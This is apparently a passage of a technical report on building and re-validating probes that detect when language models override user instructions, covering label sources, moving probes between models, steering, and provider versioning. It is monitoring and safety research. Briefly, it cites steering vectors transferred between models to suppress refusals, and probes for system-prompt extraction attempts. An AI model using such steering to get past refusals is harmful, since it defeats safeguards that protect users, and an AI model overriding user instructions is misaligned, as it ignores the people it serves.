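A generic label records whether an answer is factually correct, regardless of which model gives it. A typical dataset pairs a question, such as which instrument the band leader Count Basie mainly played, with a right answer (piano) and a wrong one (trumpet). Researchers can run both versions through any model and use the resulting activations to train a probe for that model.

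The best case for such labels comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. A linear probe they trained for Llama-2-7B-chat on one popular dataset was right 82% of the time on that dataset and 54% on others, where chance is 50%. Training on 41 datasets raised its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%. Separate probes trained on the same data reached 77% for Mistral-7B and 74% for Llama-2-13B-chat. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

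However, the test answers were also supplied. Many of the wrong answers were incorrect options from multiple-choice questions or convincing falsehoods written by GPT models. The results are good evidence that each model's activations differ between true and false text, but a model with this difference can still write a false answer.

In a 2024 paper, Simhi and colleagues tested generic labels on models' own failures. For each of three models, they trained one linear classifier on the model's own right and wrong answers to questions it knew the answers to, and another on supplied right and wrong answers. Both classifiers used the activations at the last token of the answer. The researchers tested both on distinguishing the model's correct answers from its wrong answers to questions it knew the answers to. The classifiers trained on model-specific labels were more accurate for every model,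 on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions. *HACK* reports the same result from a further comparison.

This comparison changes two things at once. The generic labels describe the world instead of the model, and the model didn't write the answers. The model might never have given a supplied answer itself, so a classifier could learn to detect surprising text, a cue that is missing when the model makes its own mistake. The generic labels did no better on Mistral, even though Mistral wrote the wrong answers in the generic set. This only partly removes the confound, because Mistral had seen the correct answer and was asked for an incorrect one, so these were not spontaneous errors. A cleaner experiment would train one probe on Llama's activations with Gemma's failure labels and another on the same activations with Llama's own labels, so that only the source of the labels differed.

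An override detector is most useful before the model replies, but generic labels have a more basic problem at that point. A language model reads from left to right, so its activations at the end of the question are identical whether the next word in the dataset is "piano" or "trumpet". If every question comes with both answers, no classifier can learn to tell the two cases apart from those activations, however varied the dataset is.

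Simhi and colleagues therefore had to train the generic classifier at the end of the supplied answer, even when they wanted a prediction from the question alone. Its predictions on Mistral were at or below chance, and results for Llama and Gemma were similar. A classifier trained on the model's own failures at the end of the question did well. Some of the gap could come from training at one position and predicting at another, so the team also trained a classifier on Mistral's own answers at the later position. It reached 60% to 70% at some layers on TriviaQA but did poorly on Natural Questions. The change of position may be enough to explain the generic classifier's failure on Natural Questions, but the source of the training data seems to have mattered as well on TriviaQA.

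For overrides, the equivalent of a supplied answer would be to take a prompt that asks for twice the correct answer and append 24, which follows the instruction, to one copy and 12, which overrides it, to another. A short program can tell the two copies apart without looking inside any model. A team could instead label prompts before the model replies, by whether they contain an unusual instruction. But every prompt in a set of conflict items contains one, so this label can't indicate which instructions a given model will override.

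### Carrying one probe between models

Two models usually have different numbers of activations at a layer, and the same position means different things in each. To use model A's probe on model B, a researcher can fit a map from B's activations to A's, as in the realignment of an updated model:

h_A ≈ M h_B + b

If A's probe has weights w and constant c, its score for a prompt that only B has read is

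w·(M h_B + b) + c = (Mᵀw)·h_B + (w·b + c)

Here Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on B with weights Mᵀw, built without labels from B.

Much of the research on such maps concerns steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. A steering vector goes through the map in the other direction, from A to B. Suppose B has the same two activations as A, except that the first is twice as large. A probe with weights (1, 1) on A becomes (0.5, 1) on B, because it has to halve B's first activation. A steering vector of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) treats probes and steering vectors separately for this reason, and notes that both cases give the same vector under a Procrustes map.

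For behaviour labels, a perfect map would be a disadvantage because the transferred probe would predict A's overrides, just as a perfectly realigned probe predicts the old model's overrides. The probe can predict B's overrides only if the map preserves some of what is specific to B. Testing this requires labels of B's behaviour, but most of the evidence uses a different measure.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) counts a mapped activation as correct if the nearest of the target model's activations for 20 test questions belongs to the same question. A map could pass this test by preserving each question's topic while losing any sign of what the model will do with the question. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses eight classification datasets to test probes transferred from a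 Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. In *Hidden in Memory*, the planted text is in the input regardless of which model reads it, so part of the signal is probably common to all the models. A Procrustes map worked there, but projecting both models onto shared principal components failed.

Steering experiments do measure the receiving model's behaviour. The stitching paper took language-switching vectors from Gemma-2 2B and used them to change the language of Gemma-2 9B's replies. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with vectors from 1- and 3-billion-parameter models, and in most cases found trends similar to those with the original vectors. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) used one model's vectors to suppress refusals in another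 and measured how often the attack succeeded.

These effects on behaviour are real, but a direction that steers a model could easily fail to predict overrides. Steering works if a large enough push along the direction changes the output, while a detector needs the small, natural differences between prompts along that direction to match what the model does with each prompt.

*CHORD* (2026), which detects hallucinations, has a more suitable design. It trains a detector with labels from one model only, then applies it to another model's activations, using the second model's labels only for evaluation. It pads every model's activations to the same length and also uses features built from relations within them, so it needs no fitted map. For overrides, a researcher could run the same test but read the activations before the reply, and compare the detector's results with those of a probe trained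 on the second model's own labels.

Probes may transfer more easily between fine-tuned models. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that probes for harmful behaviour beat chance on all 30 pairings of its fine-tuned models. These pairings are more like replacing a model with its successor than switching between unrelated models.

### A steering direction for knowledge conflicts

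The strongest sign that different conflicts have something in common inside a model comes from Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* They looked for a direction that controls whether a model answers from memory or from a passage that contradicts it. A typical pair of prompts asks for the capital of France, once alone and once after a sentence naming Lyon. Their procedure has three steps:

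1. Average the activations at the last token over the plain questions, and separately over the questions with a conflicting passage.
2. Choose the layer at which the two averages point in the most different directions, leaving out the final layer if it only reflects the answer already chosen.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. Adding the resulting vector to the activations pushes the model towards its memory, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the passage.

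Each cell in the table below shows the percentage before and after steering. The first two columns of figures give the share of answers that matched the intended source on NQ-Swap, one of the datasets used to find the directions. The last column gives scores on IFEval, the test of conventional instructions, with steering towards the prompt.

| Model | Answers from memory | Answers from the passage | IFEval |
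|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 → 56.8 | 49.4 → 55.5 | 33.6 → 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 → 54.6 | 36.7 → 56.0 | 34.9 → 36.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8 → 80.9 | 52.6 → 65.4 | 29.2 → 30.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2 → 59.0 | 45.8 → 60.2 | 25.1 → 29.4 |

Within one model, a direction found on one dataset often works on others. Steering Llama with its direction from NQ-Swap raised the share of answers from memory from 16% to 84% on the ParaConflict dataset, but only from 36% to 39% on CounterFact. The MemoTrap result is the most relevant to overrides, because the prompts ask for an unexpected ending to a familiar proverb. There, steering towards the prompt raised the share of requested endings from 30% to 53%. The improvement on IFEval is much less convincing, because all the gains except Mistral's are about as large as the reported variation in the scores.

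Although the direction transfers between datasets, Lou and colleagues found the direction and the layer separately for each of the four models. Their results support using the same procedure on different models, but they didn't test whether one model's direction works in another. The procedure increased the share of answers from memory by 48 percentage points in Gemma but only 8 in Qwen. The experiments measured whether steering along the direction changes a model's answers, so whether a prompt's position along it predicts an override is still an open question.

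### Detectors that read only text or output probabilities

A detector that reads only the prompt needs no map and works even when a provider reveals nothing about a model's internals. But it makes the same prediction for any two models given the same prompt, so when one model overrides the instruction and the other follows it, a yes/no prediction is wrong for exactly one of them. If two models have different labels on D of N prompts, the detector makes at least D errors across the two models, an average error rate of at least D / (2N).

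In the example with 1,000 prompts, the two models' labels differ on 160, so the average error rate can't fall below 8%. Predicting "followed" every time would give 16%. Even a perfect text-only detector, one that knew in advance how both models would behave, would have to choose between missed overrides and false alarms:

| Prompts flagged | Number | Old model's overrides caught | Precision, old model | New model's overrides caught | Precision, new model |
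|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that both models override | 80 | 40% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Those that at least one model overrides | 240 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 50% |

This problem barely lowers the AUC. Suppose the detector ranks the 80 shared overrides first, the 160 disputed prompts next with tied scores, and the other 760 last. Its AUC is then about 0.98 for either model, though this is a ceiling and a real detector would do worse. A text-only detector can therefore rank prompts very well for several models without distinguishing between the models on the prompts where they differ.

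Adding the model's name to the detector's input removes the limit, but the detector can learn what the name implies only from labels of that model's behaviour. A detector that reads the model's reply also avoids the limit, but it can act only after the override has happened.

Output probabilities come from the model itself, so they can differ between models on the same prompt. For very short replies, they may make training a detector unnecessary. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with one letter, sampled at a temperature of 1, its override rate is the probability it gives to its habitual letter. A run on the neutral prompt identifies that letter. For a request such as code without comments, the probabilities of the first few tokens are much less informative.

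A detector trained on probabilities can sometimes be used on another model unchanged. *The Model's Tell* (2026) trained probes on probability patterns to recognise attempts to extract a system prompt, then applied them to other models with 4 to 109 billion parameters. The probes transferred well between several pairs of models in the same family, and kept substantial accuracy for many pairs from different families. However, whether a prompt is an extraction attempt doesn't depend on which model receives it, so this result doesn't establish that one detector could track differences in how models behave.

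Probabilities are also less dependable when the prompts change. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, compared ways of predicting whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would respond correctly. One of their five tasks tests instruction following. These are the AUCs on that task, where the detectors were set up on the original prompts:

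| What the detector reads | Original prompts | Longer prompts | Rephrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first tokens of the reply | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Probabilities of the answer tokens | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Activations at the last token of the prompt | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

The probabilities of the answer tokens were the best predictor on longer prompts but useless on rephrased ones. The linear probe on activations lost accuracy on both. These results come from one model, and switching to another would add more differences. A model's confidence in its reply is also a poor substitute for the probability of an override, because a model can give its habitual response very confidently.

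### Sharing the method

None of these shared detectors has been shown to predict several models' own overrides, so it is safer to share the procedure for building a detector. A team can use the same prompts, checker, type of probe and rule for choosing a layer on every model, then collect labels, fit weights and set a threshold for each model separately. Lou and colleagues' rule for choosing a layer suits this well because it compares activations directly, without searching over task scores.

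The best method in the experiments by Huang and colleagues can be shared in the same way. It starts from a description of the steps that solve a task, such as comparing a price with a lower and an upper limit. The researchers locate the activations that carry each step, transplant them from a new prompt into runs on prompts the model got right, and check whether the output changes as the description predicts. This gave the best predictions in 8 of 10 tests with altered prompts. Researchers can use the same description for every model, but they have to find the relevant activations in each one. They also have to understand the steps of the task, which will be harder for an instruction about tone or formatting than for one about doubling a number.

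Fitting a probe to each model may not need much data. Liu and colleagues needed only ten examples from each of 41 datasets, or about 400 in all. But overrides are harder to collect than supplied wrong answers. If half of 400 examples had to be overrides and a model overrode 12% of conflict items, a team would have to run about 1,700 items to collect the 200 overrides.

A shared detector can reduce that work by narrowing down which prompts to check. In the example, the perfect text-only detector would flag 240 prompts, including all 120 of the new model's overrides, so half of the flagged prompts would be overrides, compared with 12% of all prompts. A real detector would miss some overrides, and these would tend to be specific to the new model, so the team would also need a random sample of unflagged prompts.

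## How should an override detector be re-validated on a new model or version?

Re-validating an override detector requires labels from the new model, and collecting them is most of the work. None of the published tests behind the seven-step procedure below used override labels, so even its best-supported steps are extrapolated from results on other kinds of probe.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Record the model, its input format and the detector's settings | Published cases in which these changed along with the weights |
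| 2. Test after fine-tuning, a version change, or a new template or system prompt, and spot-check after quantisation | Published for probes with prompt labels, reasoning for system prompts |
| 3. Run the new model on the stored prompts, label its responses and count the changed labels | Published for related failures, reasoning for overrides |
| 4. Add prompts for habits that the old set does not cover | Reasoning |
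| 5. Score the frozen detector, then a refitted one | Published for prompt labels and task success |
| 6. Re-set the threshold on prompts where the new model followed the instruction | Published for harmless prompts, reasoning for overrides |
| 7. Reuse, repair, refit or retire the detector by criteria chosen beforehand | Reasoning |

### What to record about the old model

A team can't tell what an update changed unless it knows what the detector was built on. The record should include:

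- the exact revision of the weights, the configuration file and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens)
- the chat template and the full system prompt, including any text that the template adds by default
- the probe's layer, token position and weights, and the averages and spreads that put activations on a common scale
- the threshold, and the false-positive rate it was meant to give
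- the sampling settings, reasoning mode, number of runs per prompt and the rule that turns runs into a label

Changes in even minor-looking fields can matter. Shire and Kim compared the configuration files of 18 pairs of models and found differences in seven. In the Mistral update that halved how much their detector caught, the text going into the model stayed the same, but the new version encoded word positions differently and no longer limited how far back its layers could attend. The next Mistral release enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 32,768 tokens. After such a change, the same prompt may split into different tokens, and a probe that reads a fixed position may read a different word.

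Hardware seems to matter much less. When Shire and Kim ran one Mistral model on two types of graphics processor, the activations were identical at only 1 of 17 layers, but the average false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer. The hardware is still worth recording, since they tested only one model.

If the old model is open, the team should also keep a copy of it. Shire and Kim had to leave OLMo-2 out of one comparison because they no longer had the model in storage when they added the test.

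### When to test, and which detectors to test first

Duan recommends re-validating after any fine-tuning and making spot checks after quantisation, where big drops were rare but did occur. A team that has already tested the model with a LoRA adapter attached probably doesn't need to test it again after merging the adapter into the weights. Only three of 720 matched pairs showed a big drop in one version but not the other.

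A new template, system prompt or reasoning mode should also trigger a test, even if the weights stay the same. Shire and Kim's results for Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, which have different default system prompts, provide some evidence about system prompts. The false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts barely changed, but the detector flagged safe prompts that sound dangerous 2.4 times as often. The weights changed too, so the system prompt may not be the cause.

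A team with dozens of detectors may not be able to test them all at once. Duan trained a model to predict how much AUC each frozen probe would lose, using only information available before anyone runs the updated model. The inputs include the type of update, what the probe detects, its layer, its accuracy on the original model and how far apart the two classes lie in the activations. Duan compared this model with lookup tables, which predict the average loss seen earlier for, say, the same update and layer.

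To test the predictor on unfamiliar cases, Duan left out one update, family of updates, type of probe or model at a time. The figures are rank correlations between predicted and actual changes in AUC:

| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |
| One type of probe | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
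| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |

Duan decided in advance to count only gains of at least 0.05, and to consider two such gains out of four a success. The predictor achieved three. When 30% of the probes could be checked, using the predictor to order them caught up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than simpler orderings did.

The gain fell short on an unseen model, the case that matters most to a team switching models. This test is weak because Duan had only two models, so each prediction rested on experience with just one. For now, a team moving to an unfamiliar model would do nearly as well with a table of past losses. Duan describes the predictor as a tool for triage that can't replace testing. Because it learned from probes with prompt labels, it also can't show which prompts the new model will override.

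### Re-eliciting the labels

The team runs the new model on the neutral and conflict versions of each stored prompt. The team then reports how many prompts are no longer conflict items, how many labels changed from "overrode" to "followed", and how many changed the other way.

In the earlier example, 120 labels changed in the first direction and 40 in the second. If the two models overrode equally often, the 160 changes would split roughly 80 to 80, and chance would almost never produce a split as uneven as 120 to 40. But some of the 160 changes would have happened without an update. To estimate how many, the team should run the old model again if it is still available. If 60 labels change between two runs of the old model, fewer of the 160 changes can be attributed to the update than if only 5 change.

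The second run also helps a team avoid mistaking chance variation for improvement. Suppose the team built its set from prompts that the old model overrode on a single run, and some of those prompts have an override rate of only 50%. About half of these will come out as "followed" on another run, so even a successor that behaves exactly like the old model will seem to have improved.

Override labels are often easy to produce because a short program can check whether a number has doubled, whether code contains comments, whether a reply contains a list or which option letter a model chose. Even so, 830 prompts with one neutral run and five conflict runs each produce about 5,000 responses. Labelling takes more work when the instruction concerns tone, style or a reader's level of knowledge, because a person or another language model has to judge the response. Long replies that follow an instruction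 in one paragraph and drop it in the next also require a judgement about what counts as an override.

Checker errors distort results most when overrides are rare. Suppose a checker correctly labels every override but also marks 1% of compliant responses as "overrode". If 12% of 1,000 responses are overrides, it produces 120 correct "overrode" labels and about 9 false ones. If only 2% are overrides, it produces 20 correct labels and about 10 false ones, so a third of those labels are wrong. A detector that catches 80% of real overrides and flags 5% of other prompts would then seem to catch only 55%. Reading every response marked "overrode" removes this error, and there are few to read when overrides are rare.

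### Prompts for new habits

The stored prompts test habits noticed in the old model. The new model may have other habits, such as ending every reply with an offer of further help or putting headings on short answers, and the stored prompts would contain no instructions against these.

A team can look for the new model's habits by reading a few hundred of its replies to neutral prompts, noting what recurs, and then writing instructions that ask for something else. User complaints and recent prompts from the product can also supply test cases. The team should keep results on new prompts separate from results on stored ones, or the change in the prompt set will look like a change in the model.

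A small batch is enough to find a serious problem but not to rule one out. If the model overrides none of 100 prompts of a new type, its true override rate on that type could still be about 3%.

### How many prompts a test needs

A detector's true-positive rate is a share of the overrides, so the error in it depends on how many overrides the test contains. If the detector catches a share p of n overrides, the 95% margin of error is roughly

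1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 overrides and a true-positive rate of 80%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or about 8 percentage points. The number of prompts needed to find those overrides depends on how often the model overrides:

| Overrides in the test | Margin at 80% | Prompts needed if 12% are overrides | Prompts needed if 2% are overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points | 210 | 1,250 |
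| 50 | ±11 points | 420 | 2,500 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 830 | 5,000 |
| 200 | ±6 points | 1,670 | 10,000 |
| 400 | ±4 points | 3,330 | 20,000 |

These are averages, so a team that runs 830 prompts has about an even chance of finding fewer than 100 overrides. To be 95% sure of finding at least 100, it would need about 970 prompts at the 12% rate and 5,900 at the 2% rate.

An AUC of 0.90 measured with 100 overrides has a margin of error of about ±0.04, by a standard approximation. That is nearly as large as the 0.05 that Duan counts as a big drop, so a test of this size can miss a real drop or produce a false one. Comparing a frozen probe with a refitted one is usually more precise, because both score the same prompts and much of the error cancels.

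The threshold depends on the prompts where the model follows the instruction. At a 12% override rate, about 730 of the 830 prompts are compliant cases like this. By Berlin's planning rule for thresholds, that gives an error of about ±33% for a target false-positive rate of 5%, which may be tolerable. For a target of 1%, the error is ±74%, which probably isn't. At a 2% override rate, about 4,900 of the 5,000 prompts are compliant, and the error for the 1% target falls to ±29%. A team with a strict target may therefore have enough overrides but too few compliant cases.

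With a fixed number of runs, it is usually better to test more prompts than to run each prompt more times. A detector that uses only the prompt, or the activations on it, gives the same score however many times the model replies. Running 200 prompts five times each therefore tests the detector on only 200 scores, when the same number of runs could cover 1,000 prompts and give 1,000 scores. Repeated runs are more useful for deciding whether an individual label has changed.

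### Choosing prompts that are likely to cause overrides

Labeling mostly the prompts that look risky is faster than finding 100 overrides among 5,000 random prompts. But overrides are then far more common in the test set than in ordinary use, so the test overstates the detector's precision there.

Suppose 10,000 prompts from ordinary use include 200 overrides. A quick screen, such as a search for formatting rules, puts 1,000 prompts in a likely group that contains 150 of the overrides. The other 9,000 prompts contain 50. The team labels a random 600 from the likely group and a random 900 from the rest, then checks which ones the detector flagged:

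| | Likely group | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the group | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Prompts labelled | 600 | 900 |
| Overrides found | 90 | 5 |
| Overrides flagged | 72 | 3 |
| False alarms | 51 | 18 |
| Weight of each labelled prompt | 1.67 | 10 |

Adding the columns gives 75 correct alarms and 69 false ones, a precision of 52%. To correct for the uneven sampling, the team weights each labelled prompt by the size of its group divided by the number labelled in that group. The 72 correct alarms in the likely group then represent 120, and the 3 in the other group represent 30. The false alarms in the likely group and the other group represent 85 and 180, respectively. The corrected precision is 150/(150 + 265), or 36%. The true-positive rate falls less, from 79% to 75%.

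Weighting removes the distortion but widens the margin of error. The five overrides among the other prompts represent 50, a quarter of the total, so catching or missing a few of them by chance changes the result a lot. The margin on the true-positive rate is about ±13 points, instead of the ±8 that 95 overrides would normally give. A random sample of 1,500 prompts would contain only about 30 overrides and have a margin of ±15 points. The team would need about 2,200 random prompts to match the selected sample's margin. The screen therefore saves roughly a third of the labelling here, and would save much more if it missed fewer overrides.

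The correction works only if every prompt had some chance of being selected and the team knows that chance. If the team had labelled nothing outside the likely group, no weighting could have revealed the overrides there. Conflict items written by hand have no such chances, so a detector's precision on them is little evidence of its precision in ordinary use.

### Scoring, refitting and the new threshold

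The team first scores the frozen detector on the new labels at its old threshold, then scores a refitted detector. The four-way comparison of old and new labels helps explain any gap between the two scores.

With only 100 overrides, setting half aside for testing would widen the margin to ±11 points. Cross-validation avoids much of this loss by splitting the prompts into several parts and refitting the probe once for each part, training on the others and testing on the one left out. Variants of one prompt must stay in the same part, or the probe will be tested on questions nearly identical to those it was trained on. Duan grouped prompts that shared a template for this reason, and Shire and Kim kept near-duplicates together in their second phase. If the team also chooses a new layer, it should choose it without using the test prompts.

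A more complex probe still needs re-validation. When Shire and Kim replaced their linear probe with a small neural network, the false-positive rate still at least doubled in 7 of 9 cases, compared with 8 of 9 for the linear probe.

The team then sets the new threshold on some of the prompts where the new model followed the instruction and checks it on the rest. The estimated-rate check on neutral prompts can give an early warning before any labels are ready.

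AUC alone is a poor basis for re-validating a detector. Duan's probes for high-stakes situations lost a median of 0.014 in AUC across all updates, but the share of these situations they caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points. A detector's performance at a strict threshold depends on the few highest scores, which contribute little to the AUC.

### Deciding what to do with the detector

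The team should write down its requirements before it sees the results, because people tend to find reasons to keep a detector that almost passes. Even researchers who know a detector well can misjudge what an update will do. Shire and Kim registered 107 predictions for their study, most of them before the results existed, and 32 were wrong or unsupported, mostly because they overestimated an effect.

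Suppose the team requires a detector to catch at least 70% of overrides and flag at most 5% of the prompts where the model follows the instruction. The decision could then go like this:

| Result on the new model | Decision |
|---|---|
| The frozen detector meets both requirements at its old threshold | Reuse it |
| It meets them only with a new threshold or realigned activations | Repair it |
| Only a refitted detector meets them, on prompts it did not train on | Refit it |
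| Neither the frozen nor the refitted detector meets them | Retire it and look for another signal |

Realignment belongs in the second row only if the repaired detector passes on the new model's labels.

The criteria also have to allow for sampling error. With 100 overrides, a detector has to catch about 78 before the team can be 95% confident that its true rate is above 70%. But a detector with a true rate of 80% would fall short of 78 about a quarter of the time. With 200 overrides, the threshold drops to about 76%, and the same detector would reach it more than nine times out of ten. A team that can't run the larger test has to choose in advance whether a result of 74 out of 100 means "keep" or "collect more labels". It should base that choice on the harm a missed override would do, which differs greatly between a chatbot's formatting and an agent that was told not to delete files.

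### Models that only the provider can open

Many teams use a model through a provider's servers and never see its activations, so they can't train probes on them. They can still use detectors that take text as input, or output probabilities if the provider returns them. The rest of the procedure applies, but it is harder to know when the model has changed.

A model's name does not always identify one fixed version. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered short names that moved to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release, and recommended exact versions for products. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that, starting with the Claude 4.6 generation, even a name without a date refers to one fixed set of weights and configuration. For example, claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed version, although the similar-looking claude-sonnet-4-5 is a pointer that could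 move to a newer snapshot.

A model name that includes a date can also come to refer to a different version. According to Google's Gemini release notes, the name gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 began to point to a newer version in May 2025. On February 26, 2026, Google announced that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on March 9, and from that day the old name led to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A team that missed the notice would have kept receiving replies, but from a different model. Google's cloud service also has names that switch automatically to each new stable model. Google says only that versions it calls stable "usually don't change".

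A model's behaviour can change even when its weights don't. Anthropic notes that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling software can change under the same model name and occasionally cause minor differences. A team can watch for this by running a fixed set of prompts regularly. If a model normally overrides instructions in 24 of 200 prompts, almost every count will fall between about 10 and 38 through chance variation alone. A weekly run would probably catch a doubling of the override rate, but would probably miss a rise from 12% to 15%.

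A team may also be unable to reuse its old sampling settings. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its interface dated October 21, 2026 rejects requests that set a temperature, and its newer models already rejected any value except the default. A team that labelled its old data at temperature zero would therefore have to run each prompt several times at the default, on both the old and new models, to make the labels comparable.

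That is possible only while the old model is still available. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model and acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies. On September 30, 2026, it gave notice that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be retired on November 30. OpenAI's stated minimum is six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, while previews may get as little as two weeks. Its own table shows less notice for some models than that policy suggests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, for example, have three months between the notice and their shutdown in January 2027. Fine-tuned versions are retired along with the model they are based on.

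When a provider announces a model's retirement, the team should therefore do a final round of runs on that model. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both the old and new models before they switch. For an override detector, those requests should include the stored conflict prompts and their neutral versions. The team should run each prompt at least twice on the old model so that it can later separate real changes from sampling noise. It should keep the responses in its own storage, because providers can shut down their tools too. OpenAI has scheduled its hosted evaluation tools for shutdown on November 30, 2026.
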